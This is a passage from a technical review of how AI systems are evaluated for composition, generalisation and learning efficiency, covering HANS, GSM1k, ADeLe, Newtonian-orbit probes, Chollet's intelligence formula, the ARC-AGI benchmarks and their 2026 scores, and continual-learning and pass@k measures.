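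None of these tests separates the composing system from the learning system, because none of them includes a lesson.

To use the table, the evaluator must also know what each system trained on. Hupkes and colleagues found many studies that relied on an "assumed shift", a difference between training and test data that the researchers hadn't checked, sometimes because they had no access to the training data. This is a serious problem with large language models, whose developers rarely publish their training data. A task that looks like a new combination to the evaluator may have appeared many times in that data.

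### A hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, avoided this problem by doing the last stage of training themselves. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". The copies began with the same BERT weights and saw the same training examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small added layer that outputs the judgment.

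On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They also agreed on most individual questions, with every copy getting the same 6,526 of the 9,815 questions right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentences designed to detect a particular shortcut. In the training data, a sentence whose words all appear in another sentence usually follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. On a related type with an extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors"), accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 per cent.

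These 100 models scored almost the same on the standard test but very differently on HANS. Most relied heavily on the shortcut, and even the best avoided it only some of the time, so the scores do not divide the models into those that understood grammar and those that didn't. HANS has only two possible verdicts, so guessing would score 50 per cent, but the models averaged 19 per cent on swapped sentences. On passive sentences ("The senators were helped by the managers"), no model got more than 4 per cent of the misleading pairs right.

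Juneja and colleagues later examined the same 100 copies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that did relatively well on such sentences and the copies that failed ended up in separate regions of the space of possible weights, with worse solutions in between. More training of the same kind would therefore probably not have turned one sort of copy into the other.

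D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the effect also occurs in models other than BERT and in tasks outside language. Across a range of applications, the same training procedure could produce models that did equally well on held-out data of the usual kind but behaved differently elsewhere. They attribute this to "underspecification", meaning that the training data and the standard test together do not determine which of these models a developer gets.

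Both studies predate current language models, and their percentages don't measure how those models perform. But they still show that a developer who tests one trained copy on one structured test learns only about that copy, because another copy trained the same way may behave differently.

### Altered mathematics problems

Researchers usually can't retrain a large language model, so they alter the test. School mathematics is convenient for this because new problems with known answers are easy to write. *GSM8K*, the set of word problems discussed earlier, has been public for years, so models may have seen its answers.

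*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, a newly written set in the same style. These are some of the models that lost the most:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
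| Gemma-7B | 51.9% | 47.6% | 4.3 |

The drops are too large to be chance, and exposure to GSM8K is a plausible cause, but they are small compared with the scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 75 to 69 on problems it could not have memorised, so remembered answers might explain six points of its original score but not the rest.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) uses templates instead of new problems. An evaluator replaces the names and numbers in a problem with placeholders, then generates as many versions as she likes. She can then measure a success rate for each problem instead of marking a single answer right or wrong. A model that solves the published version but fails most of the others has probably remembered the answer. A model that solves every version has at least a procedure for that template, as the table system has for each of its pairs, but it may not be able to combine that procedure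 with anything else.

The GSM1k models in the table are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Ordinary school problems are now too easy to reveal much about the best systems. A model with only 14 billion weights, trained on the output of DeepSeek's larger R1 model (a method called distillation), scores 90.5 per cent on GSM8K. Comparing original and altered problems is still useful, but evaluators need harder problems.

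Researchers also need to check that the altered problems are no harder than the originals. Larger numbers make arithmetic more error-prone, and an extra sentence gives the solver more to read. Length is especially misleading because small errors accumulate. Suppose a system can combine operations but performs each one correctly only with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. If it scores 90 per cent on two-step tasks, p is √0.9, or about 0.95, and its expected score is about 85 per cent on three-step tasks and 59 per cent on ten-step ones. A score of 20 per cent on three-step tasks would therefore be evidence against composition, but a score of 85 per cent would not.

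People also make more mistakes on altered problems, such as sums with larger numbers, so a drop in a model's score isn't enough to show memorisation. Evaluators can account for this by giving people both versions of the problems. Suppose a model falls from 90 to 80 per cent and a group of students falls from 85 to 77. The students lost eight points, so only two of the model's ten need a special explanation. This objection has less force against HANS, because people find swapped subjects and objects easy. A model that scores near zero on them has a weakness that people lack.

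Any published variation can also become training data. Once the templates are public, a developer can generate a million examples from them, and a model trained on these will pass without getting better at other kinds of problems. In the toy example, the developer would add 1,000 three-step procedures to the table, and the evaluator would have to move on to four steps. These tests are most informative when the evaluator creates the variation after the model's release and keeps it private. Even then, she has to guess which variations the developer might have anticipated.

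### Rating tasks by what they demand

If evaluators could measure each problem's difficulty in advance, they would know how far a score should fall. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents ADeLe, a method partly intended to make this possible. It describes tasks and systems on the same scales, so evaluators can compare the capabilities a task requires with those a system has.

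Of the 18 scales, eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention, and understanding what other people think, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, and volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it. Volume accounts for accumulating errors, since ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one, but require no more skill with numbers.

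Each scale has a guide with a description and three example questions for every level from 0 to 5 and above. A classic puzzle about false beliefs, in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has moved, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample and agree on a level for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, on an index on which researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

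The next step is to build a system's profile. For each scale, the evaluator groups the questions by level and leaves out any question that rates higher on another scale, since a failure there might have a different cause. She calculates the success rate at each level and fits a falling S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, the probability of success at demand level d is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))),

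where k sets how steeply the curve falls and a is the system's ability. When d equals a, the probability is one-half. An ability of 4 therefore means that the system should solve about half the questions at level 4, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones.

Unlike an average score, this ability score does not depend much on the mix of questions. In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62 per cent of the questions where natural science was the dominant demand. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40 per cent but leave the ability at 4.3.

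Profiles can also explain why one model gets very different scores on benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing. The distilled DeepSeek model has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem rates 2 or less on all three, and the model scores 90.5 per cent. On the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, the ratings are around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scores 13.3. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge, and the model scores slightly lower on it, 59.1 against 61.8. The harder problems are enough to explain the fall from 90.5 to 13.3, which on its own might have suggested that the model had memorised its school mathematics.

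Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which questions a model would get right. They trained a simple statistical program on the ratings of each question (plus a measure of how easy it is to guess) and on the model's past successes and failures. They compared it with a program that used numerical summaries of the words in the question and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the full text. The measure is the one Desai and colleagues used, the probability of favouring a randomly chosen correct answer over a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the averages over 15 language models:

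| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word summaries | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The predictors themselves scored nearly equally on familiar tasks but differed on benchmarks left out of their training. On those benchmarks, the program that relied on words did slightly worse than guessing, and the one that used demand ratings did best. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over from one benchmark to another.

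However, the advantage on ranking is modest. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the clearer gain is in calibration, or how closely the predicted chances match actual success rates. On new tasks, the average mismatch was about 2 percentage points for the demand ratings and 7.5 for the trained Llama model. That difference would matter to an organisation deciding whether to hand a batch of work to a model.

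Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models like GPT-4o. In the Nature paper, the 0.88 for GPT-4o is the ranking measure, not accuracy, and it applies to familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the measure is 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model and the strongest in the study. The preprint suggests that there were too few hard questions to show where the strongest models fail, a problem that will have grown with the models of 2026. The new benchmarks were also all sets of text questions, and most came from the same period as the familiar ones.

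Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. One based on civil service exams is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its questions vary more in how much knowledge of law, society and other subjects they require than in how much reasoning they require. No benchmark in the collection covered a good range of everything it was meant to measure while requiring little else. In *Scales++* (2025), other researchers use the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

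For the toy systems, a scale for the number of steps would give the table system an ability between 2 and 3 and the composing system no upper limit. It would misrepresent the table system that splits long tasks into pairs, which solves two-step and four-step tasks but fails three-step ones. The method assumes that success falls as demand rises, so any fitted curve would make three-step tasks look easier for this system than four-step ones. The scales also couldn't separate the composing system from the learning system. One scale covers "learning", but it rates how much concept-building a single question requires, and the test doesn't include a lesson followed by a later check of what has changed.

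### Teaching a model a related task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) train a model to do one task very well, then teach it a related task from a few examples and examine its predictions for other inputs. Examples alone never determine those predictions, so every learner must favour some patterns over others, and these preferences are called its inductive bias. A model that has learned the structure behind its original task should use that structure when it learns the new one.

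One of their simpler experiments involves a marker on a line of five positions. The marker starts at position 1, and each move takes it left or right or leaves it in place. "Right, right, left" ends at position 2, and so does "stay, right, stay". The researchers train a network to predict legal moves. They then assign 0 or 1 to each position at random, show the network the labels for 100 sequences, and have it label others. They repeat this with 100 random assignments.

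If the network keeps track of the position, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. Across many assignments, it should also often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. The probe measures both:

- R-IB is the probability that two inputs with the same underlying state get the same prediction.
- D-IB is 1 minus the probability that two inputs with different states get the same prediction.

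The probe needs both measures because a network that labelled every input 0 would have a perfect R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 0 means no useful bias and 1 means a perfect score. With five positions, all the trained networks chose a legal move every time. But a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. The LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

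Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the shape of these orbits accurately enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. The experiment tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn only to predict them, as Kepler did, or would learn something like Newton's more general law.

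*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer with 109 million weights that was trained on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. It did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). It was then trained on 100 small new tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are the quantities that matter in Newton's theory. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits where these quantities were very different, and different answers where they were nearly the same.

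Next they taught it to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the strength of that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor, and the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted each of five samples of them. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three didn't contain the distance. When they gave a simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of its predictions.

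That comparison favors the simple method, which receives the masses directly. In these simulations a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so nobody could work it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this difficulty by including two measured forces from each test orbit in the lesson, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the motion, and again found a wrong formula. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure.

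The paper concludes that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The experiment shows that the network failed to apply Newton's law when it would have helped, but the evidence that it uses different laws is weaker. A program that searches for formulas will return one for any set of numbers, including predictions that follow no law, and random errors could easily produce five different formulas.

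The network predicted new orbits very well, so the result doesn't show memorisation. In this respect the network resembles a single entry in the table system, which works on any text but doesn't help with related tasks.

Vafa and colleagues found a possible reason when they trained networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and then to reconstruct the board from the list of moves played. The reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had apparently kept the information needed to predict legal moves and lost much of the rest.

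The Othello experiments also raise a doubt about the probe. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with a better inductive bias do better when they learn new tasks about the board, such as judging which colour has more pieces. They combine the two measures into a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which is higher for a better bias. They report its correlations with accuracy on three such tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but omit the signs. When calculated from the published results for the same ten networks, all three correlations are negative, meaning that a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. One untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the correlations are still negative among the five networks that had learned the game.

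Those five networks nevertheless learned the new tasks better than untrained networks of the same design. The transformer trained on Othello identified which colour was ahead with 95.6 per cent accuracy, against 75.4 per cent for one started from random weights. Training on legal moves had taught it something it could reuse, although its bias scored worse on the probe than the untrained network's. The force experiment is more convincing than these ratios because it directly tests whether a model can do a new task that the supposed structure would make easy.

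The probe also works only for a structure that the researchers have thought of in advance, so a model that relied on a different but equally good description of the same system would appear to have none. But the probe is harder to train for than a published set of altered problems, because researchers can draw the new tasks at random from a huge number of possible functions. A developer who wanted to prepare a model for all of them would do best to teach it the structure itself.

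Large language models are harder to test this way, because outsiders often can't retrain them. Vafa and colleagues tried a small version with three leading models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and the model had to predict the force at the others. Most predictions were poor. The training data for all three models certainly included Newton's law, but the prompt called the numbers only "outcomes", so the models first had to infer that they were forces. A physics student might also have missed that, but nobody gave students the same prompt.

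## Tests of how efficiently a system learns new skills

Vafa and colleagues taught networks a new task and examined what the networks had learned. An evaluator can also compare what a system learns with how much teaching it received and how much it already knew. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that researchers should measure intelligence this way rather than by skill at particular tasks.

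His reason is that a system with unlimited training data, or enough built-in knowledge, can become very good at one task without being able to learn much else. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, so her play is evidence that she could learn other things, whereas a chess program's play may be evidence only of its programmers' intelligence.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope, meaning a stated range of tasks. In slightly simplified symbols, his formula is

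I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ].

Here θ is the level of skill the task requires, and w is how much the evaluator values the task. The sum covers every curriculum C (a sequence of practice) that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability.

The other three terms compare the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that does the task well enough is 100 bits long.

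- Priors (P) are the share of that program the system has before it practises. If it starts with 50 of the 100 bits, P is 0.5.
- Experience (E) is the relevant new information the system receives during practice, as a share of the same 100 bits. An example that tells the system nothing new adds nothing.
- Generalisation difficulty (G) is the share of the program that is still missing from the shortest program that handles all the practice examples. If that shorter program already copes with the test, G is 0.

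Two hypothetical systems each start with 50 of the 100 bits of information a task requires. The first gets the other 50 from practice, so P + E (prior knowledge plus experience) is 1. The second keeps forgetting what it has learned and needs 150 bits of practice, so P + E is 2. If the other terms are equal, the second system is half as efficient. When G (generalization difficulty) is 0, neither system gets any credit, because one that had merely fitted the practice examples would also pass.

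A system's measured learning efficiency depends on the range of tasks tested. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised, and he proposes measuring AI on the range of tasks that people can do.

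For the toy systems, the formula can be roughly approximated by the number of two-step tasks gained per lesson. A system that can combine its n operations gains 2n + 1 of these tasks when it learns another operation. The learning system starts with 10 operations, so it gains 21 tasks from its first lesson and 39 from its tenth. After ten lessons it has 20 operations and can do 400 two-step tasks, 300 more than at the start, for an average gain of 30 per lesson. The table system gains one per lesson and the composing system gains none.

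The evaluator has to test the systems before and after the lessons, because a composing system that came with all 20 operations would solve 400 tasks both times.

Nobody can apply the formula exactly to a language model, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task and nobody knows how much of the model's training data is relevant to that task. Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, is designed to control the formula's terms instead. Its puzzles require only basic knowledge that people have from early childhood, and each puzzle has its own rule and comes with a few examples.

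### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The first version of ARC has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle that gives the solver two examples. Each input grid contains red line segments, and the output adds light-blue diamonds that are symmetrical about those lines. The solver then has two attempts to draw the diamonds on a new grid with every cell correct.

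The puzzles rely on knowledge described by Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. This knowledge includes small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, the winning program searched through combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand, so it was a composing system. In 2024, the competition record rose to 53.5 per cent through test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each puzzle before the network answers. OpenAI's o3 then scored much higher by reasoning at length, at a cost of about $4,500 per puzzle.

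These successes exposed weaknesses in the benchmark. Most of the puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and a program with enough computing power could find many of the rules by brute force. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version, and the average person solved 60 per cent of the new puzzles.

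*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues noted that all types of system did much worse on the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, than on the first, and took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well AI can combine rules. The gap has since nearly closed. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first version and 90.4 per cent on the second. In the 2026 competition, whose entries had to run without internet access, the best system scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the winning team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

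The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning on one of them, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark's name. A developer could also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of such puzzles, the model would find very little new in the private test, even if it had never seen its questions.

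ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container and another pours paint, then use both to copy a target picture. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, had noticed both effects by its sixth move but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout, an old arcade game, and wasted its moves playing it that way.

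The Foundation released 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less than it did with the earlier versions. The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical test related to Chollet's generalisation difficulty, but it compares the games with one another, not with what a model has seen in training.

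### How the score works

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many moves a system needs to complete each level. The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the system takes, with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent.

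Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a system that completes the first three at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. The Foundation also stops a model when it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, just within that limit, would score 0.04/15, or about 0.27 per cent. The leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent at the benchmark's release, so models with such low scores may still have made progress in some games.

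The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves used by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values when their number is even. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. When the Foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it therefore means that some people solved each game, and a typical person would score less than 100.

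*Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that the baseline was the second-best player, a stricter standard than the median player, until 14 April 2026, and that the Foundation revised fifteen games on the same day. If the second-best player took 20 moves and the median player 30, a system that took 40 would score 25 per cent under the old rule and 56 per cent under the new one. Scores from before and after that date are therefore not comparable, but the change cannot explain most of the later progress, because GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43 per cent under the new rule.

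### The scores of autumn 2026

The leading score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 per cent to almost 100 in less than six months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation published on 3 September, gives results for two test setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, which uses a "provider adapter", OpenAI's software preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer models' scores from the results the Foundation released on 4 December.

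| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |

GPT-6 Astra's run on the test's 55 private games cost $26,098 in the standard setup (about $475 per game) and $18,817 with the adapter (about $340 per game). The Foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They played about nine games per session, so a person cost roughly $13 to $21 per game. In the standard setup, Astra cost less with more reasoning because it finished in fewer moves. At medium effort, it cost $48,090 and scored 38.6 per cent.

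GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. The adapter results beat the benchmark under the Foundation's standard, which is to match human efficiency on games seen for the first time.

Whether scores obtained with an adapter should count depends on what the adapter contributes. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in the official test, while OpenAI got 38.3 per cent by retaining the model's reasoning and summarising old context. Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects software that contains knowledge of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The distinction matters because specialised software can supply much of the solution. Software from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one version of a game from 0 to 97.1 per cent,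 but the model's score on another game stayed at 0.

Letting a system keep its earlier reasoning doesn't give it hints about a game, and a person who forgot her own thoughts after every move would also play badly. The adapter scores therefore seem to better indicate how efficiently these systems can learn, while the standard scores are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

### Learning, searching or practising beforehand

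Simple trial and error could earn points in an early version of ARC-AGI-3. In a 2025 trial competition, the winner scored 12.58 per cent with a small network that predicted which actions would change the screen, and the runner-up built a map of the states it had visited. Both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. GPT-6 Astra used too few moves for trial and error to explain its performance.

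It may have done its searching between moves, where reasoning does not count towards the score. Language models had already used search on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes a refinement loop built by the company Poetiq. A language model writes a program to solve the puzzle, the system runs and checks it, and the model fixes any errors. With GPT-5.2, the loop scored 75 per cent on the public puzzles for less than $8 each. The examples in each puzzle make checking easy, because a program that turns every example input into the right output probably follows the puzzle's rule.

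A new game has no worked examples, so the player has to make useful observations before it can test any rules. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of the games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking their state. If it tested possible rules against its observations and discarded those that didn't fit, it was learning how the game worked as well as searching. Chollet's formula counts the information a system receives but not the computation it uses, so a system that learns more from each move by thinking longer counts as more efficient.

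Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The model scored 30.2 per cent, nearly four times the previous record, and ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. But it improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

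Targeted training can help a system score well on a benchmark. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, that its researchers trained from scratch on ARC data alone. It solved about 76 per cent of the public test puzzles in the first version of the benchmark but only about 17 per cent in the second. The winning entry in the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3, which its developers had built for the contest, scored 72.56 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same in the standard setup, but on a different set of private games.

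The autumn scores probably reflect both earlier practice and learning during play. The models cannot have memorised the private games unless the games leaked, and they worked out each one in few moves, so they must have learned something about each game while playing it. How much earlier practice helped is unknown, which makes it hard to predict how efficiently the models would learn something that doesn't resemble a grid game.

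In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than his ARC test assumes should not take it, because comparing them with people would be unfair. Every leading language model has such priors. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a system makes in a new game, which are part of its experience, but the score leaves out the knowledge it brought to the game. Two models with the same score may therefore differ greatly in efficiency by Chollet's definition if one has practised on a million similar games.

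Evaluators could estimate the effect of practice on similar tasks by training copies of one model with and without it, then teaching both something new. Outsiders can't do this with the leading models, but they can teach them lessons from several unrelated fields, such as an invented card game, an unfamiliar notation for music and a made-up tax code. A model that had practised only on grid games should then lose its advantage.

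### Learning that lasts

The later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game build on the earlier ones, so a system has to retain what it has learned until the game ends. The score doesn't measure retention after that, so a system that learned each game very well would get a full score even if it then forgot the game.

Continual-learning benchmarks give a system a series of lessons and return to the earlier ones later. Let R(i, j) be its success rate on the material of lesson j after it has had lesson i. With three lessons, researchers can measure forgetting as

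[ (R(3,1) − R(1,1)) + (R(3,2) − R(2,2)) ] / 2,

a quantity they call backward transfer. Suppose a version of the learning system has room for only one added operation, and each lesson overwrites the last. Tests straight after each lesson would all give 100 per cent. At the end, the system would score 0 on the first two operations, and its backward transfer would be −100 percentage points. The original learning system would have a backward transfer of 0. A positive value would mean that later lessons had improved earlier skills.

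LifelongAgentBench, which Junhao Zheng and colleagues released in 2025, applies the idea to agents built on language models. The agents work through sequences of tasks involving databases, an operating system and a large network of facts. The tasks require overlapping skills, so experience with one can help with another. Giving the agents records of their past work had limited benefits, because the records contained much irrelevant material and took up space in the context. The agents in *Learning on the Job*, discussed earlier, did improve with a memory of rules condensed from their experience.

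What such an improvement means depends on the test tasks. A system can improve on repeated tasks by saving its answers, as a table does, but saved answers are not enough for new tasks that combine old lessons. An evaluator could teach the toy systems two new operations a week apart, then set a task that requires both. The learning system would succeed, while a table system that had stored each operation as a separate entry would fail.

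### The expansion closure test

Expansion closure is a proposed test for systems that grow by acquiring tools. To pass, a system has to find and adopt a new tool, improve on tasks that need it, and lose the improvement when the evaluator takes the tool away. The last step checks whether the tool caused the improvement, since practice or easier questions might explain a gain that remained without it.

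In the toy example, the evaluator could leave a program for the next-letter operation in a folder without mentioning it. The learning system from the first section might not pass, because it can add an operation that someone teaches it but has no way to look for one. A table system with a search routine might find the program, store it as a single entry and solve the one task that uses the operation alone. It would lose that task when the program disappeared, so it would meet all three conditions. To exclude it, the evaluator would need tasks that combine the new tool with old operations.

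A good learner can also fail the removal step. Suppose a system uses the program a few times, works out the rule and can then shift letters without help. Taking the program away makes no difference, so the system fails, even though it has learned more than one that still depends on the program. A fairer test would include a comparison group that never gets the program. If only the systems with access improve, the program caused the gain, whether or not they still need it.

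Passing the test would show that a system can extend itself with a tool of the kind tested. A modern coding agent that searches for software libraries and installs them might pass easily, because its developers trained it to do that. The tool would be new, but the procedure for adopting it would already be part of the agent's repertoire. Adopting tools this way still expands what the agent can do, up to the limits of the tools other people have built.

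### Different mechanisms behind one learning curve

Learning curves and ARC-AGI scores both record behaviour, so more than one mechanism can produce the same result. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program Case and Danger built without a neural network. It looks for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The third-placed entry in the 2025 competition scored 12.64 per cent on the private ones. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural network that had won that competition, the pair scored 31.53 per cent, so the two methods apparently succeed on partly different puzzles.

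A table could contain all the entries for the next-letter operation but keep them locked until someone gives the lesson. It would then fail before the lesson and succeed afterwards, as the learning system would, so a pre-test could not distinguish the two.

The evaluator can prevent this trick by choosing the lesson at random. She could replace the next-letter operation with a random code that maps each letter to a letter, possibly itself, and uses every letter once. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, such codes, too many for a table to hold a locked entry for each. But a system with one empty slot for a letter code would still pass. It could learn any of these codes from a single lesson and chain it with the ten old operations, yet be unable to learn anything else. A different kind of lesson, such as writing an *x* after every vowel, would reveal this limit. If the system had a slot for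 that too, the evaluator would have to think of a lesson that its designers had not provided for.

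## Whether current models go beyond what they already had

Researchers can test whether a model learns by training it further and comparing the problems it solves before and after. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, suits this test because it doesn't require showing the model solutions, so any gains have to come from the model's own attempts. The model makes several attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks each final answer or runs the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

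RLVR raises benchmark scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

### Measuring what a model can reach

To separate these possibilities, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A single try, pass@1, shows how reliable a model is, while pass@k for a large k shows which problems it can solve at all. Making k attempts only once gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually make a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

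pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

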